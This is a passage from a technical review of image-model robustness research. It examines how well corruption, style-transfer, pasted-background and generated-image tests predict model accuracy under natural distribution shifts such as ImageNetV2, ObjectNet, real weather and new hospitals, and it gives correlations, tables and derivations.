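So even a flawless test of background reliance reaches only 0.71, because the photographs also vary something that the test does not. ObjectNet varies rotation as well, and a third equal term on the natural side would lower the ceiling to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. A modest correlation with ObjectNet is therefore compatible with a very good background test. With unequal variances, the correlation is

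$$\text{corr}(S,N) = \frac{v_B}{\sqrt{(v_B+v_G)(v_B+v_V)}}$$

If the models differ three times as much in their reaction to artifacts as in their reliance on background, and $v_V$ still equals $v_B$, the result is 0.35.

The most important thing missing from the model is general accuracy. Better models tend to lose less accuracy under every shift. If we represent this by adding a shared term with variance $3v$ to both drops, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If reliance on generated backgrounds were unrelated to reliance on real ones, so that $B$ was a separate, independent quantity in each drop, the correlation would still be 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 that a real common cause produced without the shared term.

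Several of the other simplifications are also doubtful. More varied training photographs probably reduce reliance on both background and viewpoint, so $B$ and $V$ are unlikely to be independent. A model's reliance on wheat fields may differ from its reliance on bathrooms, even if both count as background. The effects may not be additive, since attributes can interact, as zoom and background did for the rendered orange in *3DB*. Every measured drop also contains sampling noise, which lowers the correlation.

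### Where the line bends or reverses

Miller and colleagues offered a theory of why the line is so often straight, and it also suggests when to expect trouble. Treat images as points in a space of $d$ dimensions, with two classes that form round clouds of spread $\sigma$ around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation, a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has the accuracy

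$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Now let the shift move the centre to $\alpha\mu + \kappa\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and change the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) + \frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

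The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term is close to zero when $d$ is large, since a random direction in many dimensions is almost at right angles to any weights chosen independently of it. That independence is doubtful for an attribute shift. Evaluators change the background because they suspect that models use it, so the direction of the shift is not random with respect to the weights.

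The theory also predicts that the linear relationship should break down if the shift changes the shape of the data clouds and not just their size. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 under ordinary pixel noise, which is equally strong in all directions, and 0.93 under noise with the same pattern of variation as the images.

The line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy under shift can even slope downwards. Suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the training photographs, and the test set swaps the backgrounds. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on photographs like those it was trained on and the worse it does on the swapped ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such reversals in Camelyon17, a WILDS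 dataset for detecting tumours in tissue samples from different hospitals. They took ten networks already trained on it and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Among models built on the same network, accuracy at the new hospital usually fell as accuracy at the training hospitals rose. The pattern was much clearer in another 24,000 models trained with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another.

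The decline vanished when they put all ten networks on one plot and kept only the models trained for ten passes. A study that compares one finished version of each network would therefore miss it. They found inverse trends, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, which consists of images of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Still, the normally trained Camelyon17 models differed very little in ordinary accuracy. The result is a reason for caution when choosing between versions of one network, but weaker evidence about choosing between designs. Errors in the training labels are another possible cause of inverse trends. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that these errors, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to reverse the trend.

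Averaging over images can hide a reversal, just as averaging over networks can. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which better models do worse. On 6,122 photographs from a new wildlife camera, ordinary and shifted accuracy correlated at 0.89. On 1,000 of those photographs, many of them taken in infrared or showing partly hidden animals, the correlation was −0.77. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. In PACS, which contains pictures in different artistic styles, the largest clearly reversed subset was only 6% of the test images.

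Salaudeen and colleagues selected images for a negative correlation using one group of models, then measured the correlation on another group to check that it wasn't just a product of the selection. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets of images and nearly disappeared on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal carries over to new models, but this check doesn't establish that it would carry over to new photographs.

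Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, treating the line itself as a warning sign. They are concerned with spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. Such a model could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. But if test images from a new hospital also show tubes in treated patients, the shortcut still works, the models stay on the line, and the test cannot reveal which models rely on the shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift exposes the shortcut, and proved that the line disappears under those conditions.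 Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line.

Question-answering systems allow a more direct check, because researchers have already documented many of their shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on shifted datasets with their known reliance on these shortcuts. Some of the shifted datasets were worse indicators of that reliance than an ordinary test, partly because they contained the same shortcuts as the training data.

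"Misspecified" is too strong a word if the aim is to predict accuracy in use. If the shortcuts also work in deployment, a benchmark on the line predicts accuracy there well and with little effort. The argument is persuasive when the aim is to test whether a model depends on a particular attribute, which is the usual reason for making a synthetic attribute-shift test. A missing line doesn't by itself show that a test exposes shortcuts, since plain pixel noise on CIFAR-10 also weakens the line.

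Validating a synthetic test properly requires some models that depart from the trend, which are hard to find. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built some by changing what the model learns. A standard classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, while a generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each label and picks the label that makes the image most probable. In their version, a diffusion model removes noise from the picture once for each possible label, and the classifier picks the label with the smallest error. The idea is that a background alone can be enough to guess a label but not to reconstruct the whole picture. They trained all the models from scratch and used a text model for CivilComments, a set of online comments. The figures below for shifted data are for new hospitals or for the group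 on which the model did worst.

| Dataset | Standard, ordinary (%) | Standard, shifted (%) | Generative, ordinary (%) | Generative, shifted (%) | Generative models against the standard trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | On it |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 | On it |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 | Above it |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 | Above it |
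| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 | Possibly above it |

The 19-point gain on CelebA is evidence of effective robustness, because the generative models were slightly less accurate on the ordinary test. The task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, very few of whom are blond men. The largest gain, 47 points on Waterbirds, is not evidence of effective robustness, because the generative models were also better on the ordinary test and stayed on the same line. Generative training isn't the only way to get the CelebA result, since a standard classifier trained on rebalanced data reached 68.9% on the worst group and 94.1% on the ordinary test.

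### Slopes for 23 generated shifts

Few researchers have studied how closely accuracy under generated shifts follows ordinary accuracy. Vendrow and colleagues did so for 23 shifts made with their learned class words. Six were backgrounds such as grass or water, and the others included weather, lighting, colours, accompanying objects and artistic styles. For each shift, they plotted many ImageNet models' accuracy on the shifted images against that on the base images and calculated the slope of the best-fitting line. A slope of 1 means that a one-point gain on the base images comes with a one-point gain under the shift.

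The slopes were lower for lighting than for backgrounds, with changes of colour in between. The fairest comparison is between "in the water" and "studio lighting", which lowered accuracy by similar amounts on average, so the difference in their slopes doesn't merely reflect how harsh the shifts are. The water shift had the steeper slope, so switching to a generally better model would help more with objects in water than with objects under studio lights. Some of the differences between shifts may come from the filter that removed failed images. It passed 90% of the pictures in bright sunlight but only 30% of those with an added person, and Vendrow and colleagues left out any class with fewer than five remaining images, so the slopes don't all describe the same objects.

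Comparing accuracy drops can be misleading when a slope is low. For example, a generated lighting shift might have a slope of 0.6 and a real shift might have ImageNetV2's slope of 1.11. If accuracy on base images rises point for point with accuracy on ordinary photographs, a model that is 10 points better than another on both unshifted tests scores 6 points higher under the generated shift and 11.1 points higher under the real one. Its drop is therefore 4 points larger on the synthetic test but 1.1 points smaller on the real test. Across models that lie exactly on lines with these slopes, the shifted accuracies correlate at 1 and the drops at −1, although no model has any effective robustness on either test.

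## Did corruption, style-transfer and pasted-background tests predict natural shifts?

For models trained on ImageNet, robustness to corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness on newly collected photographs. It was a better predictor for real images that differ from the training set in texture or sharpness. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 and 2021, and the findings appear contradictory unless they are separated by type of natural shift and by how robustness was measured.

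### 204 models under 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a technique meant to make them more robust, such as adversarial training or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Another 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs. The synthetic tests were 20 kinds of corruption in 38 versions, a style-transfer copy of ImageNet, and four adversarial attacks of the kind used in adversarial training.

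They calculated each model's effective robustness on the synthetic and natural tests, then correlated the two across all the models except the 78 standard ones that define the trend. For ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24 for the average of the corruptions and −0.05 for the attacks. A correlation of 0.24 means that corruption robustness accounts for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. With roughly 120 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.40, so a strong relation is unlikely.

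An average over many corruptions could hide one good predictor, so Taori and colleagues also correlated each synthetic test separately with the natural shifts. The table gives some of their results. "Video frames" are single frames from ImageNet's video collection, and "frame consistency" is accuracy on the hardest of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames.

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Frame consistency | ImageNet-A |
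|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Stylized images | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Gaussian blur, saved files | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Brightness, saved files | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Brightness, made in memory | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
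| Fog, saved files | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

No synthetic test predicted all the natural shifts. Brightness had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, at 0.56, but was a weak predictor of frame consistency. The 0.56 may be partly luck, because it was the highest of more than 40 candidates. Adversarial attacks predicted frame consistency better but were weak predictors of ImageNetV2. Fog's correlation of −0.64 with frame consistency probably comes from adversarially trained models, which beat the trend on frame consistency but perform badly at low contrast, and much of fog's effect is to lower contrast.

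The two brightness rows show how fragile these correlations are. One uses the published ImageNet-C files, which are compressed as JPEGs, and the other uses the researchers' own code, which alters each picture in memory. Both are meant to be the same corruption, but the correlation with ObjectNet is 0.48 for the first and 0.11 for the second.

A correlation also doesn't mean that training a model to handle a corruption makes it robust to the natural shift. One ResNet-50 in the study was trained on images with altered colour saturation. Its accuracy then fell by only about 1 point on such images, compared with 12 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but it still fell by 18 points between video frames, compared with 19 for the ordinary model. Networks trained on brightness changes or blur likewise gained no substantial effective robustness on the newly collected photographs.

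Part of the weak result on ImageNetV2 may be noise, because nearly all the models lie within 2 points of the trend there. With 10,000 images, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 0.46 points, although some of that error cancels when models are compared because all are tested on the same images. The near-zero result on ObjectNet is harder to explain as noise, because ObjectNet is larger and lowers accuracy much more.

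### Distortions that helped on real images

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in the same year, largely because they tested on different natural images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures distorted by two methods, AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix blends several simple edits, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes the picture through a network built for compressing or sharpening images, while randomly altering that network's weights and internal signals. The resulting picture still shows the object, but with strange textures and colours.

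An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 36.1% of the paintings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R. Style-transfer augmentation raised this to 41.5%, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix raised it to 46.8%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes went from 92.1% to 92.0%, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Speckle-noise augmentation helped much less, reaching 37.9%.

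Taori and colleagues then added the DeepAugment models to their collection and confirmed the gain. The table shows effective robustness, in percentage points, for two networks trained with both methods.

| Network | Corruptions | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14.2 | 10.2 | −0.08 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 0.25 |

Results from the same two networks therefore support both papers. The networks' robustness to corruptions carried over almost fully to renditions but hardly at all to ImageNetV2. They also had no effective robustness on ObjectNet.

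How well corruptions predict ImageNet-R also depends on which models are included. The correlation was 0.35 across models with a robustness technique or extra data, and 0.76 among those with a robustness technique other than adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks can do much better on renditions than their ordinary accuracy would predict, with up to 22.7 points of effective robustness, and pooling them with the others hides the relation. A developer could reasonably use corruptions as a proxy for renditions when choosing between augmentation methods, but not when comparing augmentation with adversarial training.

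Hendrycks and colleagues called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Their evidence is strongest for blur, where the synthetic and natural shifts are most alike. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. ImageNet-C therefore predicted which techniques would help on real blur, which is a weaker result than predicting how much they would help.

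Two of their other datasets don't fit the claim. In one, models learn to recognise types of business from North American storefronts and are tested on French ones. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 43.3%. AugMix scored 44.6% in France, while DeepAugment and style transfer did worse than no augmentation, at about 41%. The other dataset changes the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes. AugMix raised the average score under those shifts by 2.2 points, but raised the score without shift by 2.8.

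These results suggest that robustness to a synthetic shift carries over to a natural one when both change the same features. Corruptions and DeepAugment change texture and fine detail, as do renditions and real blur. Photos of French and Canadian shopfronts are equally sharp but show different architecture, which noise and blur can't imitate.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

If the features a benchmark disturbs matter, a benchmark that disturbs more kinds of feature should predict robustness to more natural shifts. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici tested this with 40 corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021).

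They first measured which corruptions are near-duplicates. For corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they trained three copies of a network: $m_1$ on images with $c_1$, $m_2$ on images with $c_2$, and a standard copy on clean images. If $R_c^m$ is model $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean images, the overlap is

$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

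The first fraction is the gain in robustness to $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, divided by the gain from training on $c_2$ itself. Suppose the standard network keeps 50% of its accuracy under $c_2$. If training on $c_2$ raises this to 90% and training on $c_1$ raises it to 70%, the fraction is 0.5. The second fraction swaps $c_1$ and $c_2$. An overlap of 1 means training on either corruption protects equally well against both.

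Each corruption then had a list of 40 overlap scores, and a clustering algorithm grouped corruptions with similar lists. This produced six categories: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts, colour distortions and a mixed group. To check the categories, Laugros and colleagues measured the accuracy drops of 21 models under every corruption. The average correlation between drops was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories.

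Finally, they drew thousands of random benchmarks from the categories and correlated the models' average drops on each one with their drops on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Categories covered | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Average correlation with the five natural sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
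| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Covering more categories raised the correlation on all five natural sets when the number of corruptions was fixed at six. The average correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680 when some categories supplied many more of the 12 corruptions than others. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, a related benchmark made of image sequences, both averaged 0.702 or less, although both had higher correlations than the new benchmarks on ImageNetV2.

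The improvement is consistent but small. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.89. Comparisons within the table are more precise than this interval implies because every row uses the same models, but a different mix of corruptions might give the highest correlation on another set of models.

All of these correlations are far above the 0.24 from 2020. Even the least varied benchmarks average 0.67, so better benchmarks don't explain most of the increase. One difference is that Laugros and colleagues correlated raw accuracy drops, which can rise and fall together because models differ in ordinary accuracy. They noted that drops are comparable only between models with similar ordinary accuracy, and reported that theirs met this condition. But their models ranged from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs, and Taori and colleagues measured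 those two at about 70% and 84% on ImageNet.

The choice of models also differs. Taori and colleagues published accuracies for 13 of the 21 models or close equivalents, enough for a rough comparison of the two methods. Across these 13, accuracy drops under corruption and on ImageNetV2 correlate at about 0.8, while effective robustness on the two tests correlates at about 0.45. Most of that gap comes from the Instagram model, which is the most accurate of the 13 and has the smallest drop on both tests. Without it, the correlations are about 0.75 and 0.7. So even with general accuracy removed, the correlation is higher in this small selection than the 0.24 found in the full collection, though with 12 or 13 models the intervals are wide enough to include 0.24.

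### Texture and shape

Averages over corruptions mix many attributes, whereas style transfer was meant to isolate texture. Geirhos and colleagues, who made the repainted version of ImageNet, also made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. If a model names either the shape's class or the texture's class, the answer counts as correct, and its shape bias is

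$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People have an average shape bias of 0.96, while most ImageNet models rely far more on texture. Geirhos and colleagues argued that a stronger shape bias makes a network more robust.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 networks. All used the same ResNet-50 architecture and no outside training data, so they differed only in how they were trained. This avoids a problem in earlier comparisons, where a change of architecture could affect both shape bias and accuracy.

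Shape bias didn't predict robustness in general. As it rose, accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 fell steadily. For networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on a group of tests made up of ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the stylized images, but not with accuracy on the other groups. For adversarially trained networks, accuracy on renditions and sketches peaked at a shape bias of around 0.5, a curve that a single correlation coefficient wouldn't capture.

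One reason for the weak results may be that the formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. A network that chooses the shape on 8 of 100 images, the texture on 2 and something else on the other 90 has a shape bias of 0.8, although it recognises few of the objects. Shape bias measures which cue a model prefers. It doesn't measure how well the model can use the cues that remain under a natural shift, and accuracy depends on that.

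Accuracy on the stylized images doesn't have this defect, but it was a poor proxy too. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, most of the tests correlated with one another; the exceptions were the stylized images and adversarial attacks. In the 2020 results, accuracy on the stylized images never correlated above 0.44 with any natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues did find that *training* on stylized images improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, so texture clearly matters there. But a random painting style destroys nearly all the original texture, while a plush toy or an embroidery changes it less, so a network that handles one well may not handle the other.

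Across the 48 networks, the best synthetic predictor was a set of ten corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C. Its average rank correlation with the other tests, excluding the stylized images and the attacks, was 0.83, compared with 0.79 for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. For these networks, the ten corruptions add little to a prediction based on ordinary accuracy.

### Pasted backgrounds

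Xiao and colleagues defined the background gap as the drop in accuracy when objects are placed on backgrounds from a random class instead of their own class. The gap was 6 points for their ResNet-50. They also showed that models could often identify the class from the background alone.

Predicting accuracy on real photographs from the background gap also requires knowing how many have misleading backgrounds, because most real backgrounds aren't random. Suppose 10% of the photographs in a natural test have misleading backgrounds, and two models have background gaps of 6 and 12 points. If the full gap applies to those photographs, the models' overall accuracy falls by 0.6 and 1.2 points. The difference of 0.6 points is little more than the standard error of a score on ImageNetV2, so the gap could accurately measure background reliance and still appear unrelated to robustness on ImageNetV2.

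ObjectNet's random backgrounds would make a fairer comparison, but ObjectNet also randomizes rotation and viewpoint, so even a perfect background test would reach a correlation of at most 0.58 in the toy model above. A set of natural photographs in which only the setting changes would settle the question.

### Street scenes in bad weather

Real weather comes closer to changing a single attribute. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared synthetic corruptions with real weather for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel as a class such as road, car or pedestrian. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes in ordinary weather from 50 cities in and around Germany. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes images at medium severity and used ACDC's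 photographs as the real test. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They concluded from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, but that is too strong because the scores aren't corrected for ordinary accuracy. The models range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and newer designs tend to be better in any weather. The result supports using corruptions to choose between an old and a new model, but it can't show that robustness to corruptions carries over to natural shifts.

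The low correlations are more informative. Models that are more accurate in general should do better on both the synthetic and the real images, which raises every correlation in the table. A correlation of only 0.349 for fog therefore suggests that the synthetic fog is a poor simulation. Real fog hides distant cars more than near ones, unlike ImageNet-C's flat cloud pattern. The brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it isn't a plausible substitute for night.

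The study covers about 26 combinations of architecture and network size. If we treat them as independent, the 95% interval is 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.05 to 0.65 for fog, so the difference between those two is probably real. Artificial frost appears to predict real fog better than artificial fog does, but this is less certain because frost's interval, 0.40 to 0.85, overlaps fog's. The result is still surprising, since the frost corruption just lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the scene. A corruption's name is evidently a poor guide to which natural condition it will predict.

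### Methods that pass on corruptions and fail elsewhere

Researchers also use corruptions to validate methods that estimate a model's accuracy without labels. One such method finds the confidence threshold that matches a model's accuracy on familiar images, then takes the share of new images above that threshold as the estimate. Another looks at how often different models give the same answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten of these methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they measured the Spearman correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. These are some of the averages over the ten methods:

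| Shifted test | Kind of shift | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | 0.746 |
| NICO++ | Natural backgrounds | 0.705 |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation, viewpoint | 0.620 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruptions | 0.576 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs | 0.565 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | New photographs | 0.507 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions | 0.485 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.185 |
| Waterbirds | Pasted backgrounds | 0.059 |
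| CheXpert | Sick female patients in chest X-rays | −0.248 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. This pattern is clear for CIFAR-10, where the methods score much higher on the corrupted images than on any set of new photographs. It is much weaker for ImageNet, where they score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-C, and their scores on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch are within 0.02 of their ImageNet-C score. The ImageNet-C score may be lower because the study used only the most severe level of corruption. The averages also slightly understate how well the methods do, because the scores from one of the ten methods run in the wrong direction on 23 of the 29 datasets.

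The ranking of the methods matters more to someone choosing between them. Rankings on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R agree well, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.77, but the correlation between rankings on ImageNet-C and the tumour images of Camelyon17 is about −0.2. The method based on agreement between models ties for first on ImageNet-C, at 0.933, and comes last on Camelyon17, at −0.637. Someone who validated this method on corruptions and then used it to choose a model for a new hospital would tend to pick a bad model.

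NICO++ and Waterbirds both change the background, yet the methods did well on NICO++ and failed on Waterbirds. The pasted backgrounds in Waterbirds are unlikely to be the cause, because the methods failed in the same way on unedited photographs of blond men and on the chest X-rays. In all three failures, the test is a group that contradicts a strong pattern in the training data, such as waterbirds on land. Models are confidently wrong about such a group, which misleads any method that relies on confidence. The NICO++ test images have different backgrounds, but they aren't selected to contradict a shortcut. So knowing which attribute a test changes is not enough to predict whether results will carry over to another test of the same attribute.

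### Models trained on web-scale data

The 2020 correlations were computed mostly on networks trained only on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger, more varied datasets improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it did so inconsistently. Networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images gained up to about 1.6 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while one trained on 300 million images from Google gained none. The highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, the 29.1 points mentioned earlier, also came from a model trained on extra data.

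This gain was mostly absent on corruption tests, where the Instagram networks scored only 0 to 2 points above the trend implied by Taori and colleagues' figures. Corruption tests can therefore rank networks wrongly, even when they share an architecture. A ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 65.6% on corruptions, while one pretrained on Instagram scored 60.8%. On ImageNet-R, however, Hendrycks and colleagues measured the Instagram network at 75.8%, and no network trained without extra data in the 2020 collection exceeded 57.8%.

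This may be due as much to ImageNet-R as to corruptions. Instagram is full of drawings, toys and tattoos, so a network trained on it may already have seen many renditions. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection, which has about ten times as many labelled images but few renditions, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. The benchmark's natural shifts may not be distribution shifts for a web-trained model, in which case there would be no loss of accuracy for a synthetic test to predict.

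The correction for general accuracy is also doubtful for models like CLIP, because it assumes that ImageNet accuracy measures performance on familiar data, and CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels. A trend fitted to ImageNet classifiers is therefore the wrong baseline for these models, and the 0.24 from 2020 can't be treated as a property of them. The evidence from the Instagram networks suggests that corruption tests could predict natural shifts even less well when models differ mainly in their training data.

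Estimating accuracy without labels may be easier for networks that start from CLIP than for those that start from ordinary ImageNet training. Yu and colleagues compared the two on the artistic styles of PACS. Three of their four best estimation methods ranked the CLIP-based networks more accurately, possibly because those networks are less overconfident.

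## Where have generated shifts ranked models as real ones do?

Agreement is clearest for street scenes. Across 40 segmentation models, scores on generated rain, snow and night images correlated strongly with scores on real photographs of the same conditions, and ordinary accuracy was a much weaker predictor. For fog and Indian roads, the agreement depended on which generator made the images. Few other studies compare generated and real versions of the same shift across many models, and hardly any do so for texture or material.

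### Forty models on generated streets

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2024) wanted to test street-scene models in conditions for which no photographs were available. They added a network called ControlNet to Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make the generated images follow a given layout. They trained ControlNet only on Cityscapes photographs, their automatic captions and their masks, which give the correct class of each pixel.

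To make a test image, they took the mask and caption of a Cityscapes validation photograph and added a phrase such as "in snow" to the caption. The generator then produced a new image of a snowy street with the same layout, so the original mask could serve as the correct answer. The process used no photographs of snow beyond those in Stable Diffusion's original training data.

The comparison used 40 public models, all trained only on Cityscapes. Their synthetic scores came from generated images of fog, rain, snow, night and "India", and their real scores came from ACDC and the Indian Driving Dataset, a collection of street scenes from India. The table gives the Pearson correlation of three other scores with the real score. SDXL is a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

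| Real shift | Ordinary Cityscapes score | Generated test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Generated test, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Accuracy on the Cityscapes photographs that the developers already had was a good guide to accuracy in fog and in India, and the default generated test did no better. Cityscapes accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy at night, where the generated test was most useful. For night, the 95% interval is 0.09 to 0.63 for Cityscapes accuracy and 0.73 to 0.92 for the default generated test.

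### What remains after ordinary accuracy

Loiseau and colleagues did not correct these correlations for ordinary accuracy, so some of the agreement could come from models that are simply better at everything. Their figures still put a lower limit on the rest. Let $r_{12}$ be the correlation between generated and real scores, $r_2$ the correlation between Cityscapes and real scores, and $q$, as before, the correlation between the models' deviations from the two trend lines. If $r_{12}$ is larger than $r_2$, then

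$$q \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}^2 - r_2^2}{1 - r_2^2}}$$

For night, the generated scores account for 72% of the variation in real scores ($0.85^2$) and the Cityscapes scores for 15% ($0.39^2$). The generated scores must therefore account for at least 57 of the 85 percentage points that the Cityscapes scores leave unexplained. That is about two-thirds, so $q$ is at least 0.82.

The same calculation gives a correlation in effective robustness of at least 0.78 for snow and 0.75 for rain. For fog and India, it gives no positive lower limit with the default generator, so those tests may add no information beyond ordinary accuracy. With SDXL, the lower limits are 0.68 for fog and 0.81 for India. Effective robustness is measured here with a straight line fitted to raw scores. The positive limits are all far above the correlation of 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between corruptions and ImageNetV2.

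Some of that agreement is between types of model. Loiseau and colleagues list real night scores for seven architectures:

| Model | Real night score (%) |
|---|---|
| Semantic-FPN | 11.75 |
| MobileNetV3 | 13.32 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 16.28 |
| PSPNet | 16.58 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 30.58 |
| SETR-PUP | 37.25 |
| Segmenter | 40.19 |

The first four are convolutional networks and the last three are transformers, with a gap of 14 points between the groups. A test that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each at random would still have an average Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this ranking. The generated night images show an advantage of transformers that Cityscapes scores don't show, which is useful for choosing a design, but they are weaker evidence for choosing between two transformers. The 40 models belong to only about 15 families, and if each family counts as one observation,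 the interval for night widens to 0.60–0.95.

### Similar order, different scores

Four of the models show what the generated test gets right and wrong about snow.

| Model | Cityscapes (%) | Real snow (%) | Generated snow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 36.6 | 34.4 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 57.3 | 43.9 |
| SETR | 76.9 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

The four models rank in the same order on generated snow as on real snow, although SETR is only third on Cityscapes. But the best and worst models are 25 points apart on real snow and only 12 apart on generated snow. MobileNet scores about the same on both, while SETR scores 15 points lower on generated snow.

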